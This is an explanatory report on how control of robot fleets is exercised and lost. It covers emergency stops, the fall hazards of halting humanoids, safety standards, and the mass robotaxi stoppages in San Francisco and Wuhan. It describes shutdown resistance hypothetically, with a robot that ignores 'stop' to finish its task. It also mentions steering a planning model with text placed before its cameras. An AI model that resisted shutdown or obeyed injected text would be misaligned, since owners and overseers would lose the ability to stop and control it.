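# Loss of human control over robot fleets, and whether personal robots could refuse or overpower their owners

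## Who gives a robot fleet its orders, and how control can be lost

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share a maker or operator, software, and a channel for remote commands. Driverless taxis already work this way. Makers of humanoid robots, which are roughly human-shaped and do jobs a person could do, are starting with factories and warehouses, and some plan to sell to households later. A few makers talk about a robot for every person.

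A fleet robot takes commands from several parties, including its buyer, whereas an older industrial robot, such as a welding arm, repeats a fixed program for the plant that bought it. Loss of human control over a fleet can therefore mean that all the robots stop, that a stranger commands them, that the software does not do what its owner tells it, or that the maker uses the robots for its own purposes. Following a single order through the machine helps show where each of these can happen.

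### From a spoken order to a motor

When the owner of a household humanoid says "clear the table", the order passes through roughly the same steps in most designs. Makers differ in how much of the processing happens on the robot rather than on their own computers.

A microphone on the robot or on the owner's phone picks up a spoken order, and speech software turns it into text. The system should then check who is asking (authentication) and what that person may command (authorisation). A phone app usually does this with an account and password. A voice interface may check neither, in which case a guest, a child or sound from a television can trigger an order as easily as the owner. An intruder who has the owner's password can send orders from another country.

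Unless the robot carries all its software on board, the text then travels over the internet to servers that the maker runs or rents, often with pictures from the robot's cameras. These servers record which account goes with which robot. The maker's staff can issue commands from them, and a government with power over the maker may be able to compel the staff to do so. A break-in at the servers is much worse than a stolen password because they connect to every robot in the fleet.

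Next, an AI model on the server or the robot plans the steps: find the plates, stack them, carry them to the sink, leave the half-full glass. It uses the order, the camera images and standing instructions that the maker wrote and the owner may never see. The maker gives orders in advance through those instructions and the model's training. A Mint report from the Automate trade fair in Chicago describes traditional industrial robots as "deterministic", meaning that they follow fixed rules and produce a constant result. Humanoids that do many jobs are "probabilistic", so the same order on two evenings can lead to two different plans. If the model fails to distinguish text in the camera images from the owner's orders, an outsider may be able to influence the plan by placing text in front of the cameras, without breaking into any system.

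When the software is unsure, some operators use remote assistance, in which people elsewhere advise the machine or steer it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, needs these staff as well as cars to grow, as Stumpf notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. In a household, the person steering would work for the robot's maker as an employee or contractor and would see the owner's kitchen through the robot's cameras.

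Motion software turns each step of the plan into joint movements and then into motor currents, and corrects them many times a second so that the robot keeps its balance and grip. This software generally runs on the robot because a round trip to a server takes too long. A remote assistant may be able to control the motion software directly. Otherwise, changing its behaviour requires replacing it with an over-the-air update. The maker signs the new software with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key before installing anything. The public key can only verify signatures, so producing one requires the secret key. Whoever holds the secret key can rewrite the software at any link that accepts updates, on every robot that trusts the key, and so determine what those robots do when told to "clear the table" without giving them an order.

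The last component before the motors is the safety controller, a separate and simpler computer that can stop the robot regardless of the main software's commands. It monitors a few quantities, such as speed, force and the distance to the nearest person, and does not need information about the owner's request. In a strict design, the network can send it only a stop signal, so an intruder who controls the planning model still cannot make the arm move faster than the controller's speed limit.

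Some new safety systems for humanoids are less strictly separated from the robot's main software. At the Chicago fair, the chip designer Nvidia announced a safety system that interprets sensor data about hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when they are safe. Amit Goel, who directs robotics at the company, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" must exchange information often, and that Nvidia built a software layer on which the two run together. Fort Robotics, a company in Philadelphia, sells controllers and software that also take in data from devices mounted around the workspace, such as a person's position and pose. A controller with more information can slow the robot where a cruder one would halt it. But each added connection gives someone another place to feed in false data, and each part that both computers share could lead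 to a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables the main software and its safeguard together.

An owner's spoken command or press of the stop button affects only one robot, while the server and the signing key can be used to control the whole fleet. This difference, more than any property of the AI model, makes a fleet a different problem from many separate machines.

### Emergency stop, remote disable and update

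People often use "kill switch" for three controls that work quite differently.

An emergency stop is a control, usually a red button, that a person nearby can use to put one machine into a safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm after a fault. The stop should not depend on a network or on the machine's main software. For many machines, the safe state is standing still with the power off, but a heavy two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone.

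Remote disable is a command sent over a network to switch off one robot or a whole fleet. It can stop ten thousand machines that nobody could reach in person, but only while they are connected and the command channel works. It also creates a risk, because the person who sends the command may be mistaken or an intruder.

An over-the-air update changes how the robots behave from then on, but does not by itself stop them. It is the normal way to repair a fault that all of them share. It is slower than the other two controls because each robot must download, check and install the new software, and often restart. In the long run it is also the most powerful of the three, because it can remove the remote disable function. It can also weaken an emergency stop if the button sends its signal through software that the maker can replace, but not if the button cuts the circuit directly.

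### Four failures

Four kinds of failure need separate names, because a remedy for one can make another worse. The table-clearing robot can illustrate each.

- Mass stoppage: many robots of a fleet halt at once and nobody can promptly put them back to work. The maker's servers go down, and every robot of the model freezes with plates in its hands.
- Hijacking: an outsider gains the power to command robots that belong to others. A stranger finds a server password and starts moving robots in a thousand kitchens.
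- Disobedience: the robot's own software declines or works against a legitimate order, including an order to stop. The owner says "stop", and the robot goes on stacking plates because the planning model gives priority to finishing the task.
- Capture: someone with authorised access, such as the maker or a state, turns the robots against their owners' wishes. The maker sends out a properly signed update that makes the robots record what people say at dinner.

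Hijacking and capture can use the same channel and look identical to someone at home with the robot. A hijacker has no right to the access but a captor does, so better passwords help only against hijacking. Disabling robots remotely may end a hijacking, but it may also be the means of a mass stoppage or a capture.

Disobedience here means not following a legitimate order, so a robot that declines to hit a neighbour is not disobedient. Its owner might disagree, so it matters a great deal who decides which orders are legitimate. The most discussed form of disobedience is shutdown resistance, which is behaviour by an AI model that prevents or delays its being switched off.

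Ordinary accidents fall outside all four. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Each was a mishap with a single machine, and the facts given do not show that anyone took it over or that its software worked against an order. The makers say they know of no case in which a humanoid seriously hurt or killed someone. But so few humanoids operate near the public that this record is weak evidence of what a large fleet would do.

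### How many robots there are

Robotaxis are the clearest case of a fleet already in public service. People familiar with Waymo's plans told the news site Semafor, as cited by Stumpf, that the company has roughly 4,000 cars and aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The cars are concentrated in a few places, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). In September 2026 they completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

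In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, according to its third-quarter results, reported in DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*. Its competitor WeRide had over 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, and Baidu's Apollo Go service covered 30 cities by October, according to *小马智行* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide together run more than 8,500 vehicles, not counting Apollo Go. Goldman Sachs estimated the world's commercial fleet at roughly 7,000 in 2025 and expects about 1 million in 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*.

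The number of humanoids is harder to establish. For the first half of 2026 the market researchers disagree by a wide margin:

- about 19,100 shipped worldwide, in the count by Smart Analytics Global that WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) carries;
- over 22,000, in Counterpoint Research's count, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*;
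- nearly 25,000, in the count by the research firm IDC that Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*;
- over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, a claim by a Chinese industry alliance that ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) sets against the lower figures.

The alliance has an interest in a high number, and differing definitions may explain part of the remaining gap. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's statistical body, counts robots as humanoid if they look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people. It doesn't require legs, and it excludes consumer and military models. By that definition, it counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, compared with about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots installed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions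 in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of the 7,000 did no productive work, as research institutions bought them or companies used them to generate training data. Carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

Even on the highest of these counts, only tens of thousands of humanoids have been delivered so far. By Counterpoint's figures, two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, shipped about three-quarters of the half-year's total. If each company runs one update channel for all its robots, updates signed with just two keys could reach most of the world's new humanoids.

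### The forecasts

In an interview with the finance channel of China's state broadcaster CCTV on 23 September 2026, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk described a future in which everyone has a personal robot that can look after ageing parents and watch and tutor children, according to the channel's own text (央视财经, 2026). He expected a billion humanoids within ten years at the latest, perhaps 10 billion in fifteen years and 100 billion in twenty. He saw a 90% chance of this prosperous future and a 10% risk that humans would be replaced. He had made much the same forecast at a G20 ministerial meeting on 1 September, as Gomez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*.

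The interviewer asked how society could prevent a few technology giants from monopolising resources, and Musk answered that a few people would not hoard the robots, because there would be enough to meet every human need. His answer addresses who would own the robots, but not who would hold the servers and signing keys. A billion robots in a billion homes could still get their updates from a handful of companies. Musk also said that once robots had finished everything people wanted, they would start on other work of their own accord, but he did not say who would direct that work.

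Musk has a large personal stake in the forecast. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, and his 2025 pay package includes a target of delivering 1 million of them within ten years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Tells Young People to Study Broadly*. The article adds that his figure of a billion is a forecast for the whole world, not delivery guidance from Tesla. Fortune reported that his earlier goal was a million Optimus robots by the end of the decade, or even by 2029. Agibot and Unitree currently ship far more robots than Tesla and the other leading American makers, according to a comparison relayed by WAM.

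Mint reports that Morgan Stanley researchers also forecast a billion humanoids, but by 2050, with a market worth $7.5 trillion. The bank's financial interest is less direct than Musk's. Investment banks earn fees when companies raise capital and when clients trade, and humanoid makers are raising a lot of money. For example, Agility, an Oregon humanoid maker, plans to go public at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

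Rough arithmetic shows how far apart the two dates are. Counterpoint expects shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026. If shipments started at 50,000 that year and then doubled every year, makers would have delivered about 100 million humanoids by the end of 2036, including any that had worn out. That is a tenth of Musk's billion. To reach the billion by then, shipments would have to multiply by a little more than 2.5 every year, and would pass 600 million in 2036 alone. The world's carmakers build fewer than 100 million vehicles a year. Shipments are now growing faster than the required rate, since Smart Analytics Global's half-year count rose from 5,100 to 19,100 in twelve months. But such growth is much easier from a base of a few thousand.

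Meeting Morgan Stanley's date would require growth of only about 44% a year. Musk's path would need shipments of about 2 million in 2030, and Morgan Stanley's a little over 200,000. Shorter-term forecasts fall between the two, with Smart Analytics Global expecting shipments of half a million by 2030 and Bank of America 1.2 million.

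## Stopping a walking robot

Anyone who works or lives beside a humanoid will sometimes need it to stop at once, because a child has run in front of it or its arm is moving towards someone's face. A factory arm has a red button that cuts power to the motors. Brakes then clamp the joints, bolts hold the base to the floor, and the arm stays where it was without relying on software.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motion software keeps correcting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint republished, that a humanoid stopped in this way could crush someone.

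Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the "fail-passive gap". A fail-passive machine reaches its safe state by losing power, and the usual safety standards for machinery assume that machines work this way. The four Siemens engineers compared a humanoid with their company's reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, in which two contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the supply. Engineers can use data on the parts of such a system to calculate how often it would fail dangerously. The whole path from button to contactors would do so about seven times in a billion hours, or once in roughly 15,000 years of continuous use. In a humanoid, the balance software has to bring the robot to a safe state, and nobody has established a comparable figure for that software.

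### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a manual for factory arms, lists them. The three ways have very different effects on a two-legged robot.

| Category | What the machine does | What happens to a two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | It falls from whatever position it was in |
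| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | It halts on its feet, then falls unless it has first sat down, knelt or settled onto a support |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | It halts and keeps balancing for as long as its software, sensors and battery work |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, categories 0 and 1 may be used to shut a machine down in danger, but category 2 must not be and is meant for changes of operating mode. This rule is sensible for most machines, because a fault can restart a motor that still has power. But category 2 is the only stop that keeps a humanoid on its feet, and the rule makes it unavailable in an emergency.

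A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled stop before cutting power, so it can prevent a fall if the robot ends in a posture that needs no power, such as sitting or kneeling. Getting into that posture takes time and clear floor, though, and the robot may be holding a pan of hot water or helping someone out of bed.

The Siemens engineers ran into the same difficulty with a Unitree G1, a child-sized humanoid that moved small cubes between two stations in their test cell. Their stop command makes the robot halt and stay standing, using power to balance. They suggest that this "tentatively" resembles category 1, but leave the classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops internally and when its power goes off. On the definitions above, a robot that stands under power indefinitely looks closer to category 2. The category determines whether the halt can count as an emergency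 stop.

### The energy of a fall

How dangerous a fall is depends first on the robot's mass and the height of its centre of mass. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged model called 4NE1 that weighs 176 pounds, or about 80 kg. If the centre of mass of such a robot is 0.9 m above the floor, the energy that gravity can release is

mass × gravity × height = 80 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 706 joules.

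A 7 kg bowling ball would have to drop about ten metres to land with the same energy. This energy is an upper limit for a fall from standing, because a robot's centre of mass is still some way above the floor when it is lying down, and its joints absorb part of the energy. Walking at 1 m/s would add only 40 joules.

How the robot falls also matters. If a 1.8 m robot with evenly spread mass topples without bending, its head hits the floor at about 7.3 m/s (26 km/h), faster than an object dropped from the same height. The fall takes about 1.3 seconds from a five-degree lean. A healthy adult who is paying attention might get clear in that time, but a toddler or someone in bed probably would not. Someone hit by the robot's hips would take a slower blow than someone hit by its head, but would then have 80 kg lying on them.

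Neura founder David Reger told the Wall Street Journal that if the company's 4NE1 robot detects a fault, such as a knee joint that no longer responds, it first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, folds onto itself like an imploding building. Folding brings the robot down roughly where it stood instead of across the nearest 1.8 metres of floor. Gravity releases the same amount of energy either way, but joints that resist the movement can turn some of it into heat. Reger offered no test results. Folding may also require power and working software in the remaining joints, in which case a robot with a dead battery could still topple.

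Other makers use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. "It will not fall," says co-founder Yuzhe Qin. Such a robot stays upright when its drive power is cut, but it can't climb stairs.

Makers of legged robots still have to plan for falls, which happen even in demonstrations. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports, based on footage circulating online, that Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at an event in Hangzhou in October 2026.

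### A stop in mid-step

A walking robot can fall while stopping even if its power stays on. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but it generally can't freeze with one foot in the air. It first has to put that foot down where it can stop the body's momentum. If the robot brakes harder than its balance software can handle, it falls.

This makes the stop slow. In the Siemens cell, a light curtain (a row of beams across the open side) detects a person, and a safety controller outside the robot sends a stop signal by radio. This takes about a tenth of a second. The robot then needs between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, and Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. If the radio delay reaches its permitted limit of 192 milliseconds, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds.

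The standard for positioning light curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. At that speed a person covers almost 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, so the curtain must be at least that far from the robot, plus room for an outstretched arm and for the robot's own movement towards the person. The test cell measured 3 metres by 1.5. A humanoid that needs a second to stop may therefore need more empty space around it than its work requires, and few kitchens have that much room.

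Speed makes stopping harder still. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a stopping program trained for the G1 and tested in simulation from 179,650 starting positions taken from recorded human movement. The robot stopped upright from 96.4% of them. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the robot reached the limit of what it could recover from between 2 and 3 m/s, about a jogging pace. On a physical G1, stops failed in 5 of 90 attempts during the three easiest of five test movements, and in 28 of 30 during the hardest. The researchers had not recorded the robot's posture in these trials and inferred the falls from the output of the same software that predicts them, so the hardware result is weaker evidence than the simulation.

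In that prediction software, two neural networks estimate whether a stop would succeed. The robot attempts one only if both estimates have been favourable for five readings in a row, which takes a tenth of a second. Otherwise it goes into damping, in which the joints resist movement while the robot sinks or falls. In one simulated test, the rule wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that would fail. It also rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 stops that would have succeeded, so the robot would have gone down in about one in ten of the cases where it could have stayed on its feet. On movements unlike those in its training, a classifier that combined the two estimates wrongly approved 18.5% of the stops that would fail.

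Even a robot that keeps its balance can hurt someone by stopping. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a G1 that took objects from a conveyor. Its emergency program moved it into a fixed standing posture without any information about nearby obstacles. Most unsafe stops in simulation happened because the upper body hit something as it moved into that posture while the feet stayed still. The risk was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down an object, when a household robot would also be likely to have a person within reach.

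### Digit's successive safety systems

The third generation of Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot, had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's own account, *Built for the Real World*. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell when communication with the controller failed.

A safety system that works by radio has to stop the robot when the signal drops out, because otherwise a dead transmitter would leave the robot running with no way to stop it. But if stopping cuts the robot's power, any loss of signal can make it fall over.

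Agility then put the safety controller on board Digit. The company also added a handheld control for the customer's staff and a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before the power is fully off or when the link drops. Agility doesn't describe Digit's posture at the end of this stop, so it's unclear whether the robot stays up once the power is off.

The Siemens engineers tested how the G1 responds to a lost link. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its cable and stopped the external safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is an improvement on a robot that falls over when the radio fails, but twelve successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as one in five.

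Agility still keeps every Digit robot it has deployed behind physical barriers when the robot's movement or balance could endanger people. Tech Briefs (2025) reported that Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, told a trade fair audience in 2025 that there were no "cooperatively safe" humanoids. She meant robots that can share a space with people but don't handle the same objects as them. She added that the industry lacked even a basic red button to stop a humanoid.

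Agility wants its fifth-generation Digit robot to work near people without barriers, at a safe distance. For this it relies partly on Halos, the Nvidia safety system announced at the Chicago fair. Nvidia says Halos combines a robot computer, called IGX Thor, with safety software. Agility is building both into the part of Digit that detects people. Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory that helps makers prepare their products for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland, according to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026).

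Better detection is valuable because a robot that detects a person from further away has more time to slow down. However, it does not keep the robot upright after it is ordered to stop, and Ding and colleagues found no route to certification for that part.

### The robot on the floor in Beijing

In August 2026, a humanoid robot fell during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and thrashed on the floor. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, reported from footage by the Chinese portal Cnwest that it rolled around like a "capricious child". NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes several engineers trying to restrain the robot, seemingly unable to switch it off immediately. Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist for Mint, writes that they had to pin it down before they could switch it off.

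There is good evidence that the robot fell and thrashed. The claim that staff had no other way to switch it off is inferred from video, and the usual explanation, that its remote-control link had failed, apparently is too. NDTV gives that cause only as "reportedly", and none of the three outlets names the maker. There is no sign that the software was working against an order, so the case involves an accident and a poor means of stopping the robot, not disobedience.

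Cutting the power would have been the right response here, because a robot lying on its back can't fall any further. Sudden loss of power is dangerous while a humanoid is walking, but once it is down the danger comes from keeping it powered, so the best way to stop it depends on its position. A tilt sensor connected to the safety controller could distinguish the two positions. A stop switch would be of little use if people had to come within reach of the flailing limbs to press it.

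### Why the stop has to bypass the AI model

A spoken "stop" passes through most of the same steps as any other order. The microphone may miss it over a vacuum cleaner or from someone whose face is against the floor, and the AI model that plans the robot's tasks has to let it override the current job. That model may have crashed, or an intruder may control it. Each step might work nearly every time, but engineers can't calculate a dangerous failure rate for the whole chain as they can for a button and two contactors. Voice control is convenient for interrupting a task, but it can't replace an emergency stop.

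Bhargava asks for a switch that cuts the power to the robot's movement and works without Wi-Fi, remote servers or the robot's cooperation. The switch should be independent in this way, but cutting the power makes a walking robot fall. A better arrangement would run a wire from the button to the onboard safety controller. The controller would signal the balance software to halt the robot and lower it to the floor, and would then cut the power. If the robot had not reached the floor after a few seconds, the controller would have to either leave a possibly faulty machine under power or let it drop. Dropping it is probably acceptable in a fenced warehouse, but neither option is good when the robot is carrying a person down the stairs.

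So a humanoid's stop can work independently of the planning model and the maker's servers, but it still depends on some complex software. The balance program may be a neural network, as in the work by Long and colleagues. In the Siemens cell, the stop signal goes to an ordinary computer on the robot that also runs the balance software. Ding and colleagues make no safety claim for that computer. If it crashed, the robot could lose both its balance and its stop, which would be a common-cause failure.

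Stopping a robot should also have different access rules from other orders. Anyone in danger, including a visitor or a child, has to be able to halt the robot, so the button can't require a password. Restarting can involve more checks. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays still until someone has cleared the area and confirmed on a screen that work may resume. A false alarm on a factory arm interrupts production for a few minutes, but on a humanoid each one carries some risk of a fall. Remotely disabling a whole fleet would create that risk for every robot that was walking at the time.

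### The unfinished standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard for walking robots, ISO 25785-1. Work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting. The Wall Street Journal reports that the expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. ISO's public summary, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, lists it as a committee draft under consultation. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a European version is also planned, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from early 2027, before the standard is due.

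The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Makers would have to deal with all significant hazards in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The summary does not give detailed requirements, such as how quickly a robot must stop or what it must do when it can't stay up. *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, has a chapter on stability. According to The Robot Report's summary, the group asked for measurable definitions of stability, test methods and rules for behaviour in a fall. Without an agreed measure, makers can mean different things when they call their robots stable.

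Experts disagree about how much intelligence belongs in the safety system. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of Fort Robotics and a member of the American group that advises ISO, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that hard stops are too crude for humanoids. He wants robots to slow down or change course depending on the situation, and to stay in constant radio contact with a controller for the whole site. His company sells such equipment. He is right that a robot that slows early will need fewer emergency stops, but it still needs a stop that works when radio contact is lost.

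A second dispute concerns learned software. Sun and colleagues claim that their neural network, which predicts whether a G1 can stop safely, can meet safety integrity level 2, a grade that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. They base this on a setting at which the network recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation. At that setting it also raised false alarms in 38% of safe states, and in the test on a real robot it recognised only 94.1% of unsafe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that network, later wrote that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide the failure figures required for certification. Their position is more convincing, because accuracy on test data does not show how often the hardware and software will fail in service.

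Robot makers have a prominent role in settling these questions. The leaders of the American delegation in 2025 came from Boston Dynamics, Agility and a robotics trade association, according to Tech Briefs. Manufacturers know the machines well, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own designs can meet.

ISO 25785-1 will not apply to homes. It covers only workplaces that bar the public or restrict its access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It would probably not have covered the humanoid on the floor in Beijing, both because a crowd was present and because the robot was reportedly under remote control. Household robots are covered by ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. Consultation on the revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), closed in November 2024, and a European standards catalogue lists the new text as not yet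 published.

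## Robotaxis that stopped all at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

Driverless taxis stopped in large numbers in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. In San Francisco, the cars were waiting for remote assistants, whose answers came too late. In Wuhan, the cars halted in traffic, and Baidu, which runs the service, has not disclosed why. Neither case shows signs of a hijacking or of software acting against an order.

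### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and takes its turn. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and it stays at the junction until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) gave the fullest timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The time of the public announcement comes from Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site.

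| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, answers slow down, and some cars stand at dark junctions |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or bring them back |
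| Shortly after 7 pm | The company announces the suspension |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the Commission's definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

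Crews had to fetch the remaining cars. Waymo counted 62 retrievals, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counted at least 63. Police, firefighters or other emergency staff moved two cars. KQED and SFCTA also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure must count stops rather than cars, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

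Even so, the stoppage disrupted the emergency services. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency responders. SFCTA lists at least three cars that directly obstructed crews. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo blames the number of requests from its cars. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came in a "concentrated spike" and a backlog built up. Before Waymo published this account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* whether the blackout had cut the cars' wireless connection or the cars had rejected the advice they received. Axios reported that mobile networks had also failed, so lost connections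 may have made the backlog worse.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. Waymo's managers had warnings, since the lights began to fail five hours before the backlog and their own facilities lost power two hours before it. But Waymo also designed the cars to wait for an answer. Cars that pulled over by themselves after a set time would have depended much less on managers reacting quickly.

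### How a queue for human help grows

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, KQED reports. Some of the operators work in the Philippines. But according to SFCTA's account of the same hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of operators to cars. It is also unclear whether 70 is the number on duty or on the payroll. The figure still allows a rough estimate of how a small staff copes with a surge.

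Suppose that 20 of the 70 are free to help in San Francisco and that each request takes one minute. They can then answer 20 requests a minute. Suppose also that 800 cars are on the road, and that each of them asks a question once every 25 minutes while it is moving. The cars start by sending

800 ÷ 25 = 32 requests a minute,

which is 12 more than the staff can handle. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 500 cars are still moving, because 500 ÷ 25 = 20. The other 300 cars are standing still, and each waits 300 ÷ 20 = 15 minutes for its answer. The queue would reach almost nine-tenths of that size in the 55 minutes between 5 pm and the suspension of service.

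Ending the service doesn't clear the streets immediately, because cars returning to their depots also encounter traffic lights that have lost power. If each of the 800 cars needs two more answers from staff to reach a depot, the staff must give 1,600 answers, which takes 80 minutes.

All of these inputs except the total of 70 are assumptions, chosen to be roughly compatible with Waymo's published totals, and the result is very sensitive to them. No lasting queue would form if 32 assistants were free instead of 20, or if each car requested help half as often. A staff that copes easily on ordinary days can therefore be close to the point where more than a third of the cars are stopped, and its response times on those days would give little warning.

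Smith raises another problem that this calculation leaves out. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the first car in the queue for help can't move until a later one does, the assistants waste time by answering requests in the order they arrive. Someone has to look at all the stuck cars together and decide which to free first.

At Waymo's ratio, a million household robots would need about 23,000 assistants. If every robot sent a question at the same moment, the assistants would need 43 minutes to answer them all, assuming each answer took a minute and they did no other work.

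### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 pm on a Tuesday, police in Wuhan began to receive calls about Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Lu Guanggu was a passenger in one that had stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that he repeatedly tried and failed to reach customer service. About half an hour later, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue".

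At about 10 pm his car drove itself to the side of the road, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. He stayed inside because he didn't know where he could safely walk, and got away at around 11 pm, after police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. He estimated that he had been stuck for nearly two hours by 10 pm, so either some cars stopped well before the first calls to the police or he overestimated.

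Another passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually opened the door and left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Other passengers could also open their doors, but traffic was passing on both sides. Wang mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. The police reported no injuries.

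A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Their share of the fleet is unclear because sources disagree on its size. The Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline reports about 400 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan, while an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article gives over 1,000.

In the early hours of 1 April, the police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said that the investigation was continuing. That is all the authorities have confirmed about the cause. The more detailed accounts rest on weaker evidence:

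- Customer service staff and the voice message in Lu's car spoke of a network problem.
- Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. This was an outside expert's opinion.
- Unnamed people in the industry told the Chinese outlet The Paper that an unexpected event had probably triggered a safety self-check, HK01 reports.
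- An article on the Chinese portal ifeng stated in July that a lost connection to the cloud had made the cars stop. It gave no source.

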